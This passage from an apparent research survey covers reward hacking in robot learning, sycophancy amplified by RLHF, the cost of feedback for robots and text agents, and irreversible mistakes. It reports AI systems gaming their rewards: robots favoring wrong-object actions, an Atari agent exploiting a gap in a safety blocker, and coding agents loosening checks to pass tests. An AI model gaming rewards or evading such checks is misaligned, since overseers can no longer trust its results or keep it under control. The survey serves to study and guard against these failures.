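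All the training took place in simulation, so this test shows that the habit carries over to a real robot, but not that a robot trained on hardware would learn it. It probably would, because Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes in videos of the real robot before training. Those failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

### Two reassuring numbers

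Robometer passed two checks that a team might reasonably run before trusting a reward model. It separated successes from failures, and the robot succeeded more often as training went on.

The usual measure of separation is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.85. But of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that mostly made little progress, and only 72 involved the wrong drawer. Against the 352, Robometer got 0.914. Against the 72, it got 0.539, which is barely better than guessing. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

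$$0.83 \times 0.914 + 0.17 \times 0.539 \approx 0.85$$

The easy failures therefore make the hard ones difficult to notice. The rising success rate is misleading for a related reason: many attempts early in training are useless, and the robot can replace some with successes and others with wrong-object failures. Anyone who tracked only success in the five runs from the second starting policy would have seen steady improvement. In those runs, 302 tests that had previously ended in some other failure became successes, but another 189 became wrong-object failures.

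### How training changes the mix of outcomes

A short calculation explains why both outcomes rise. Suppose training looks for the policy $\pi$ that gets the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt and $r(\tau)$ is its reward. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ over the new policy's attempts, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one.

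At the best policy, moving a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. This means that the net value of a little extra probability,

$$r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

must be the same for every attempt. (A constant term from the derivative cancels out.) Setting this expression equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

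where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales. To get the new frequency of a whole class of outcomes, multiply its old frequency by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ within the class and rescale in the same way.

The drawer results give a worked example. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. With $1/\beta = 2$, and using each class's average reward in place of its individual rewards, the calculation is:

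| Outcome | Starting rate | Average reward | $e^{2r}$ | Rate × $e^{2r}$ | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% | 48% |

The close match partly comes from choosing 2 for $1/\beta$. Using average rewards is also an approximation, because a few high-scoring attempts can raise the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ well above what the average reward suggests. *CriticHack* instead reweighted all 512 individual attempts and set $\beta$ to match the measured increase in reward. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over all eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. The rule therefore predicts the direction of both changes but underestimates the rise in wrong-object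 failures, perhaps because real training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, which was 0.32 here. Wrong-object failures scored 0.61, so they increased. Failures don't have to outscore successes for this to happen, so a reward model can rank successes first and still be unsafe to train on.

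The result of stronger training depends more on which attempts get the very highest scores. A test of this used a restricted version of the task, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. At that point, anyone monitoring the success rate would notice a problem. Across 26 restricted settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89.

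### A check before training

The prediction needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a team can make it before training begins. The team runs the policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores it with the reward model. It then compares the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they could replace, which in the drawer task are all the attempts. This takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run.

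A second task shows why a failure's score should be compared with the scores of the attempts it could replace. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. Decoy stacks therefore had to be compared with target stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one position. With a nearly red decoy there, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would favor the decoy. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. The researchers predicted no such problem in two other arrangements, where training eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%.

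The check was right in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. This is strong evidence for two tasks and one kind of failure. But the check can only find a failure that somebody has thought of. A team that labels attempts by which drawer opened won't find out whether the reward model also gives higher scores for slamming the drawer, unless it labels that too. The check can also miss rare failures, since a few hundred attempts may not contain any.

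### Removing the credit for the wrong object

Once the check finds a problem, someone has to change the reward, because gentler training only slows the rise in wrong-object failures. The researchers tried scoring each attempt under the instructions for both drawers and subtracting one score from the other, but the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

The successful fix was to edit the scene before Robometer scored it. After each attempt, the simulator returned to the moments of the eight camera frames, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed it beside a cabinet whose drawers had hardly moved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged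 0.61.

Training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, similar to the results with the ground-truth reward. In the troublesome stacking arrangement, it eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

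In a control, redrawing the frames without moving anything still produced the bad habit, which confirmed that the improvement came from putting the objects back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, also failed. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than that, so the rule withheld the reward for nearly every success. Training with this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

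This repair needs a simulator during training because it uses an image of how the scene would have looked if some of the changes hadn't happened. A simulator can draw that image because it stores the position of every object, while a camera in a kitchen records only what happened. Image-editing software might produce a rough substitute, but its errors would become a new source of false rewards.

A simulator that stores the position of every drawer can usually compute whether the right one opened, and a reward based on that calculation worked just as well as re-rendering. The advantage of re-rendering is that nobody has to write a separate success rule for each task.

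Human labels may be more practical for a robot that practises on hardware. The researchers trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures, then multiplied its output by Robometer's score. With the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. In principle, people could supply those labels by watching videos. But the classifier did equally well without Robometer, and it worked for only one task, so the method lost much of the appeal of a general-purpose reward model.

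### The same rule in language models

Nothing in the reweighting rule refers to a body. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses it to explain why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. The attempts are now answers to a question, and the two outcomes are agreeing with the false belief and correcting it. (The paper writes $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.)

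Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement at 0.6 on average and correction at 0.4. With $1/\beta = 2$, the weights are $0.2 \times e^{1.2} = 0.66$ for agreement and $0.8 \times e^{0.8} = 1.78$ for correction, so agreement rises to about 27%. If the starting model never agreed with this false belief, the rule would leave agreement at 0%.

The paper tested this on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, a model produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more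 common on the questions where it had the higher average score and less common on the rest, as the rule predicts.

The proposed repair also resembles re-rendering, since it reduces the reward for agreeing with false beliefs by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires detecting such agreement reliably, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The paper derives the correction mathematically but doesn't test it in training.

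The errors have different causes, however. A person watching the robot would see immediately that it had opened the wrong drawer, so human labels can correct the reward model. In the theory of sycophancy, the reward model can reproduce its raters' preferences perfectly and still reward agreement, because the raters prefer it. More labels from the same people would then preserve the error. This supports the optimistic claim about embodiment when the outcome is as obvious as an open drawer, but not when the rater can't see it.

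The check is easier to run on text agents. Researchers can produce 128 answers to a question and score them without resetting a room. They can also change one sentence of a prompt while keeping everything else the same, the kind of comparison that required a simulator for the robot. They still need to know which answers are correct, which is easy for trivia and much harder for medical or political advice. With a real robot, it is often easier to label an attempt correctly than to run it. A cheap position sensor on each drawer would have given the correct label in every *CriticHack* case, but most objects a household robot handles won't have one.

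## How much feedback can a physical agent get?

For short tasks, a robot gets far less feedback than a text agent. Each attempt takes the robot minutes and usually requires some of a person's time, while a text agent can make thousands of attempts at once. This slows down learning skills, but it matters more for alignment because ruling out a rare failure takes a very large number of attempts.

### What one attempt costs

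Most of a physical agent's time is spent on things other than attempting the task. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a session in which a robot arm made 200 attempts to route a cable through clips. The attempts contained 104 minutes of motion, but the session took about 5.2 hours. On average, each attempt involved about half a minute of motion and took more than a minute and a half in total, with the rest spent resetting the scene, placing objects and pausing.

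One person can supervise several robots at once. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), one operator supervised four robots and collected 600 attempts in 6 to 8.5 hours, depending on the method and model. On average, each attempt took 36 to 51 seconds of the operator's time and about three minutes of robot time.

Someone or something also has to label the result. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses a written rule for each task. For a robot that scoops candy, the rule checks for candy-coloured pixels in the raised scoop, then checks that enough candy has left the scoop over the right container. These rules were right more than 95% of the time, but people still had to reset some of the scenes. Motors, cables and grippers also wear out, and so do the objects the robot handles, so a cardboard box that has been folded a hundred times no longer folds like a new one.

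*CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that practise without regular resets, names human resets as a limit on real-world reinforcement learning. One solution is to teach the robot a second task that undoes the first, such as taking a cup back out of a cupboard, but this doesn't work if the cup is broken.

Coding agents need resets as well. Each attempt needs its own software environment, called a sandbox, which the training system has to set up and later reset (*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). But this is cheap. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that sandboxes added 1.7 to 4.0% to the cost of the graphics processors in three groups of training runs at Amazon.

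Adding robots shortens training but doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of attempts. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained robots to put a bowl on a plate until they succeeded 80% of the time. Two robots needed 325 attempts each, four needed 147 each, and eight needed 64 each, so the total fell only from 650 with two robots to 512 with eight. A robot training alone needed about as many attempts as each robot in the group of four, partly because its background never changed, which also made its experience less varied.

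### Attempts in recent training runs

| Training run | Attempts | What the attempts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robots, in Zhai and colleagues' bowl task | 512 | One task |
| RL-100, a robot-learning system, making orange juice | 1,890, including 109 demonstrations | One task in two parts |
| 96 robots packing phones, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 9,834 | One task |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a large language model | About 750,000 in 30 training steps | 1,568 prompts per step, mostly coding |
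| A small language model with 1.7 billion parameters | 4.1 million | 256 problems per step |

The RL-100 figures come from a comparison by Ankile and colleagues. The large language model is from Xiaomi, which reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that the model's reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. The last row is from *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), which used the small model for experiments. The small model's run had more than 400 times as many attempts as the 96 robots made in a working day.

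Whole companies operate on an even larger scale. Yan and colleagues report 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, although there were fewer attempts than sandboxes because grading uses separate ones. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one unit of the Chinese company DeepSeek's system supplies about 3 million sandboxes a day for training and testing.

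These totals exaggerate the robots' disadvantage at learning a particular skill. MiMo-V2.6-Pro made only 16 attempts at each prompt in a step, while the phone-packing robots made thousands of attempts at the same task. Robots that start from a good VLA may need little practice. After an average of just 19 minutes of data collection per task, Dong and colleagues' robots succeeded in all 30 test trials of each of eight tasks.

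Text agents have a much larger advantage in variety. Tens of thousands of different prompts give an evaluator many more chances to find an unwanted behavior than thousands of attempts to put a phone in a box.

### One score after five minutes

Many robots get a sparse reward, usually a single score at the end of a task. In Wang and colleagues' fleet experiment, that score could come after five minutes of making tea. A robot that takes 50 commands a second receives 15,000 in that time, and the score doesn't show which ones helped.

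A yes-or-no score provides at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, the average information per attempt is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when the robot succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

Working out which actions led to success or failure can take many attempts. Suppose a robot sometimes grips the teapot awkwardly in the first minute, which lowers its chance of success from 80% to 60%. A researcher comparing only final scores would need about 80 attempts with each grip for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per attempt, that would take more than 13 hours. A value function like RECAP's can attribute part of a failure to the earlier grip, but it must learn to do so from the same final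 scores.

Sparse rewards work best when the agent already succeeds fairly often. Dong and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to bring the success rate to about 40% before starting reinforcement learning. In a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, Ankile and colleagues found that an existing method reached 84% success when the starting positions varied little, but 0% when they varied widely.

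Text agents have the same difficulty. *MiMo-V2.6* discards a group of 16 attempts if all pass or all fail, because comparing attempts with the same result gives the model nothing to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 85% of the groups for that problem will contain no successes and be discarded.

### Rewards along the way

Reward shaping can make a reward dense, so that the robot gets scores throughout an attempt. It then gets a score that reflects its bad grip after one minute, without the noise from the other four minutes. But each intermediate score is also another chance to earn reward without doing the task.

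Zhai and colleagues' model, VLAC, shows both effects. It estimates how much closer the second of two camera images is to the goal and, like the scorers in *Large Reward Models*, it learned this from the timing of frames in recordings. For frames at times $i$ and $i+\Delta t$ in a successful recording of length $T$, the label is

$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In a five-minute recording, moving from the one-minute mark to the two-minute mark is worth 60/240, or 25% of the remaining task. Moving back is worth −60/180, or −33%. If the model scored both moves correctly, a robot that kept doing and undoing that minute of work would lose 8 points per loop. But if the model underestimated the backward step and scored it at −20%, the robot would gain 5 points per loop and could score higher by repeating the loop than by finishing the task, like the boat that circled the lagoon.

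With VLAC's dense rewards, robots improved from about 30% to about 90% success on four tasks within 200 attempts. Zhai and colleagues used these rewards in every version they compared, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster robots learn from them than from a single final score. Each final success rate also comes from only ten trials.

Zhai and colleagues also measured how closely VLAC's progress estimates followed the order of the video frames, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Given one example of the task, the model scored 0.89 on videos of successes and 0.44 on videos of failures. They take the gap as evidence that VLAC can detect failure. But a score of 0.44 means the estimates still tended to rise during failed attempts. Some of that rise may be justified, since a robot can do several steps well before dropping the bowl, but the rest would reward movements that only look like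 progress.

A sparse reward can also be wrong, as the candy rule sometimes was, but it gives the robot only one chance per attempt to fool the evaluator.

More detailed rewards don't always make hacking worse. On some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the test result, 0 or 1, by scores for the quality of the code and the way the agent worked, so a failed attempt gets no reward however good it looks. On other tasks, a grader compares the attempts that passed and gives more credit to the better ones. Audits found that models trained without this grader increasingly suppressed errors and loosened checks to pass the tests. Robot training could use the same design, canceling all intermediate rewards if the robot fails a final check. But then a robot that never succeeds would learn nothing from its partial progress, and dense rewards are meant to make that learning possible.

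### Ruling out rare failures

Once a robot mostly succeeds, the remaining failures may be too rare to find by practising. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A team therefore needs about $3/p$ attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$. Thirty successes out of 30, as in Dong and colleagues' tests, leave open a failure rate of nearly 10% on that task.

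The table assumes that robots take three minutes per attempt and run nonstop, and that text agents take one minute:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | 96 robots | 10,000 copies of a text agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 16 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 65 days | 5 hours |

The last row takes 150,000 robot-hours. At the phone-packing fleet's actual pace, it would take 305 working days, and people would have to reset and label all 3 million attempts. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. If a million household robots each did ten tasks a day, there would be ten failures a day.

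A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 million attempts to about 4.7 million. The calculation also relies on several assumptions:

- Every label is correct. If the evaluator misses half of the failures, the team needs twice as many attempts. If it always misses broken glass under the sofa, no number of attempts will help.
- The attempts are typical of real use. Three million attempts in a laboratory without children reveal nothing about what the robot does around a child.
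- The attempts are independent. Repeating the same few starting positions gives much less information than the count suggests.
- The policy stays the same. After an update, the old attempts no longer strictly count, and a robot that keeps learning never stays the same for long.

The five-hour estimate for text agents also depends on software being able to label the results. If a person spent five minutes reading each answer, 3 million answers would take 250,000 hours, more than the robots' entire test. The text agent's advantage is therefore greatest for failures that a program can recognise, and it could disappear for failures such as subtly manipulative advice.

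In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than American drivers' rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

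Teams can find common failures faster by choosing which starting positions to test. In one of Ankile and colleagues' examples, a policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. Their method returns to positions where the robot has failed and uses the remaining attempts to explore new ones. Together with a model that picks the best of several possible actions, it raised final success by 10 to 34 percentage points over HG-DAgger. But the method needs some failures to begin with, and a one-in-a-million failure would probably never appear in the few hundred attempts made in such a project.

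### Simulators and learned world models

Simulation can supply the missing attempts. The drones in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained for 2 billion steps of 0.01 seconds each, or about 231 days of flight, in an hour and 35 minutes on one graphics card. Simulating a robot that handles cloth and sees through cameras would be much slower, but could still run overnight without anyone present. *Zetta-RSR* collected simulated data unattended for five hours, although its count of human work excludes the time spent preparing and debugging the simulator.

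A learned world model saves much of that preparation by predicting what the cameras would show after each action. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adapted one to a new task with 100 recorded attempts, then trained the robot's policy inside it for 25 to 35 hours. This is slower than Dong and colleagues' 19 minutes of practice, but nobody has to reset anything. The model can miss rare events because it learns from what the recordings contain. An event that happens in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of being absent from all 100.

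Putting the simulated and real results of *CriticHack*'s drawer experiments side by side gives one measure of how well a simulator predicts what happens on hardware:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Wrong-object failures in simulation | Wrong-object failures on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 11% | 14% | 8% |
| After training on Robometer | 27% | 18% | 25% | 24% |
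| After training on the actual drawer position | 31% | 20% | 16% | 10% |

The simulator ranked the three policies correctly by success, but real success rates were about 36% lower than it predicted for each policy. Applying the same reduction to the simulated rate of wrong-object failures would have given 16% for the Robometer policy, but the real rate was 24%. Some of this difference could be chance, since each policy had only 120 real trials, but a correction that works for success rates may still not work for harmful failures.

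Tests on hardware have a similar limitation. When Zhai and colleagues changed the lighting, the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0 model fell from 27% to 3%, and their own model's rate fell from 75% to 57%. Ankile and colleagues cite a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 trials with the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory.

For rare failures, the gap between simulation and reality sets a limit that more computing power cannot remove. A real attempt can fail in two ways: the simulator also shows a failure, or the simulator shows a success and is wrong. So

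$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{simulator wrongly shows success})$$

Billions of simulated attempts can make the first term tiny. But a team would need about 3 million physical attempts for comparison to show that the second term is below one in a million, and simulation was meant to avoid running that many. The errors are also likely to concentrate where safety matters most, such as how hard a gripper presses on skin, the way hot oil spills, or what a frightened child does next.

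Simulators are much more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a simulated robot hands someone a knife blade first, the team can safely recreate the situation and run a few physical trials to check whether the real robot does the same.

Software environments have a smaller version of this gap. Yan and colleagues took 500 reference solutions to coding problems and found that 15 passed or failed depending on the test conditions, such as whether the program could reach the internet. That 3% is far too high for tests to rule out a one-in-a-million failure. Developers can often remove such differences by copying the real conditions exactly, but they cannot copy the people who will use the agent.

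### When physical trials tell us more, and text agents have to wait

A physical attempt gives an agent more information than the final score alone. When a robot drops a cup, its cameras and joint sensors record how the cup slipped, which can teach it about weight and friction without human labels. Written descriptions of cups leave out most of this. But this information improves competence more than alignment, because it shows how the world works and not how much the cup's owner minded the loss.

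Robots can also do useful work while they collect feedback. In Ankile and colleagues' experiments, the robot and its operator together completed 98% of the attempts made to collect training data. A business that needed the work done anyway would get the feedback partly for free.

Text agents are taking on longer tasks, where feedback is scarcer. Each attempt in *MiMo-V2.6* used roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and on many coding tasks the main feedback was whether the tests passed. If its reinforcement learning ended at the 30th step, each attempt used for training cost about $3.50. An agent that plans a company's hiring or designs a drug may not find out for months whether its work was good, and running more copies of it doesn't make the result arrive sooner.

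Ten thousand copies of a text agent working on day-long tasks would need 300 days to complete 3 million attempts, compared with 65 days for the 96 robots on their three-minute tasks. How much feedback an agent gets depends on how long its tasks take and how quickly someone can judge them, as well as on whether it has a body.

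## What changes when mistakes cannot be undone?

A patient team could collect millions of physical attempts, as long as each failure left the robot and its surroundings fit for another try. But some failures can't be undone. If a robot burns a child, neither careful work afterwards nor more time and money for practice can make up for the injury.

### When there is no way back

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) defines irreversibility by which states an agent can reach. An environment is strongly connected if, for any two states $s_i$ and $s_j$, some policy starting in $s_i$ has a chance of reaching $s_j$. Most physical environments instead split into regions, and some moves between regions go only one way. A state is reversible if it lies in the same region as the agent's starting states, and irreversible otherwise.

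Whether a mistake can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. A robot arm bolted to a table can't retrieve a mug from the floor, but a person can pick it up in seconds. If the mug is broken, the person can't undo that either, but can buy another. Some injuries can't be repaired at all. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "catastrophe" for errors that nobody can make up for.

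Most guarantees in learning theory assume that every mistake can be undone. Under a typical guarantee, an agent's average regret per step (the reward it loses compared with a good policy) shrinks towards zero over time. The agent can achieve this by trying everything, because good performance later outweighs any early mistake.

Plaut and colleagues show how this fails with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that picks at random loses half of the available reward on average, however long it runs. Any other rule does at least as badly in one of the two possible worlds. Some analyses avoid this result by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard, because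 no action there would earn more.

Suppose a robot faces ten unfamiliar actions, one of which destroys it. If it tries them in random order, the fatal action is equally likely to come at any point, so the robot reaches it on try (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 on average. If it stops after three tries, it still has a 30% chance of being destroyed, and it learns nothing about the other seven actions. Asking a mentor about each action takes ten questions and doesn't risk destroying the robot.

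Ten questions are cheap, but a robot that needs them in every new room will soon exhaust its mentor. It also can't rely on gradually making fewer mistakes. Imagine that its chance of a fatal mistake is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The average risk per step falls towards zero, but the chance of surviving $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\dots\times\frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

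When mistakes cannot be undone, an agent's total risk across all its steps has to stay small, which is a much stronger requirement than a small average risk per step. For example, an average risk of one in a thousand per step adds up to about one expected error over 999 steps.

### A guarantee for agents that ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent with a mentor must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never makes a fatal mistake. An agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The 2025 paper shows that under this assumption an agent can also do its job well.

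At each step, the agent observes the state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, the mentor shows it what they would do, so an unfamiliar state costs one question instead of ten. Nobody resets the agent, it may never see the same state twice, and it never observes its reward. Its regret after $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{mentor}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{agent}}]$$

Here $G_{\text{agent}}$ is the total reward the agent earns over the $T$ steps, and $G_{\text{mentor}}$ is what the mentor would earn by doing the whole job from the same start. An agent that falls into Hell when its mentor would have reached Heaven rightly loses reward at every later step.

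The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows, and the class is simple enough to learn from examples. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal.
- Advice carries over between similar states. If the agent is in state $s$ and uses the action the mentor would choose in $s'$, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most $L\lVert s - s'\rVert$, where $L$ is a constant and $\lVert s - s'\rVert$ is the distance between the states.
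- The agent can measure exactly how far its current state is from the ones where it asked before.

The agent uses a learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It then looks for an earlier state, within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, where the mentor chose the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to keep improving its predictions.

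When the agent acts on a wrong prediction, the mentor must have chosen that action in a state within $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so the added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$. The random questions limit how many predictions are wrong. Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ so that this number times $L\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, which keeps the total risk small.

If $n$ numbers describe each state, the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than roughly

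$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help both go to zero. Over time, the agent performs about as well as the mentor.

In practice, the bound is very weak. Ignoring constants, over a million steps it allows the agent to ask questions at 3% of steps if one number describes the state, 53% if ten do, and 93% if a hundred do. With ten numbers, it doesn't fall to 1% until about $10^{44}$ steps, and a camera image contains many thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that starting with existing data could help a great deal.

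A household robot would also violate the assumptions. A hot pan and a cold pan can look identical to its camera, so it would treat them the same and wouldn't ask the mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues compare their distance requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The mentor also has to answer before the robot acts, and a person can't do that when a glass is already slipping. Even if every assumption held, the robot would only be about as safe as its mentor, and a mentor who can't see the child behind the counter would give it bad advice.

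### Early experiments with blocking and asking

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without a single catastrophe. In three Atari games, they defined certain events as catastrophic, such as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. A person watched the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent. A separate neural network, the blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

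In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents learned to play well without any catastrophes, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

An earlier blocker for the game Road Runner had failed badly. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the blocker didn't recognise that the agent was about to die, and went there to be killed. The agent had learned through practice to exploit a gap in the blocker, as other agents learn to exploit gaps in a reward.

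Large penalties without blocking the agent's actions didn't work either. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting the penalty for entering the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn, which would be impossible if the first visit were fatal.

The main obstacle was human labour. The time needed to train a blocker is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of examples the blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames, and the same calculation gives 110 days. In other words, the safer an agent already is, the longer someone has to watch it to collect enough examples. Saunders and colleagues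 estimated that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, would take at least a year. They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment.

Xie and colleagues wanted robots to learn without a person watching them. Their simulated robots learned to recognise when they were stuck, for instance because a peg had fallen off the table, and then asked for help. A person reset the scene and labelled some of the recorded states as reversible or irreversible. This took few labels because once a robot enters an irreversible state, every later state in that run is also irreversible. The person can find where the change happened by checking the middle state of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and repeating this, so about 17 checks are enough to label 100,000 states. The robots also received a lower reward for irreversible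 states than for reversible ones.

A task with a mug needed 80 resets and one with a peg needed 124, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. These robots asked for help when they believed they were already stuck, which works if the mug is on the floor but is too late if it has broken. Plaut and colleagues' agent instead asks before it acts.

Later methods need much less human attention. Lin and colleagues' program for calling automatic helpers cut human intervention to under 1%. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the person judging every frame with a vision-language model and needs only one label per attempt, for whether anything unsafe happened. But none of these methods learns complicated tasks without a single violation, which was Saunders and colleagues' original aim.

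### Copies, rehearsals and rollbacks

A text agent that works on software can often avoid irreversible mistakes because developers can copy its environment exactly. Before an agent reorganises a customer database, for example, developers can let it work on a copy, inspect the result and throw the copy away if something is wrong.

| Precaution | Software | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Try it somewhere harmless | Run the command on an exact copy | Use a simulator that estimates friction, weight and how people will react |
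| Compare several options | Start each one from the same saved state | Predict the results, since a real attempt changes the scene |
| Undo the action | Restore the saved files | Clean up, repair or replace, if possible |
| Pause | Freeze the program and its files | Stop the motors while gravity, heat and momentum carry on |

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies some of this to robots. It trains a VLA in a learned world model and predicts how unsafe the result of each action would be. The VLA can then make mistakes without harming anyone, but only the kinds of mistakes the world model can predict. Saunders and colleagues considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, notes that the consequences of unsafe exploration by a robot differ in kind from those of generating text.

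### When stopping is dangerous

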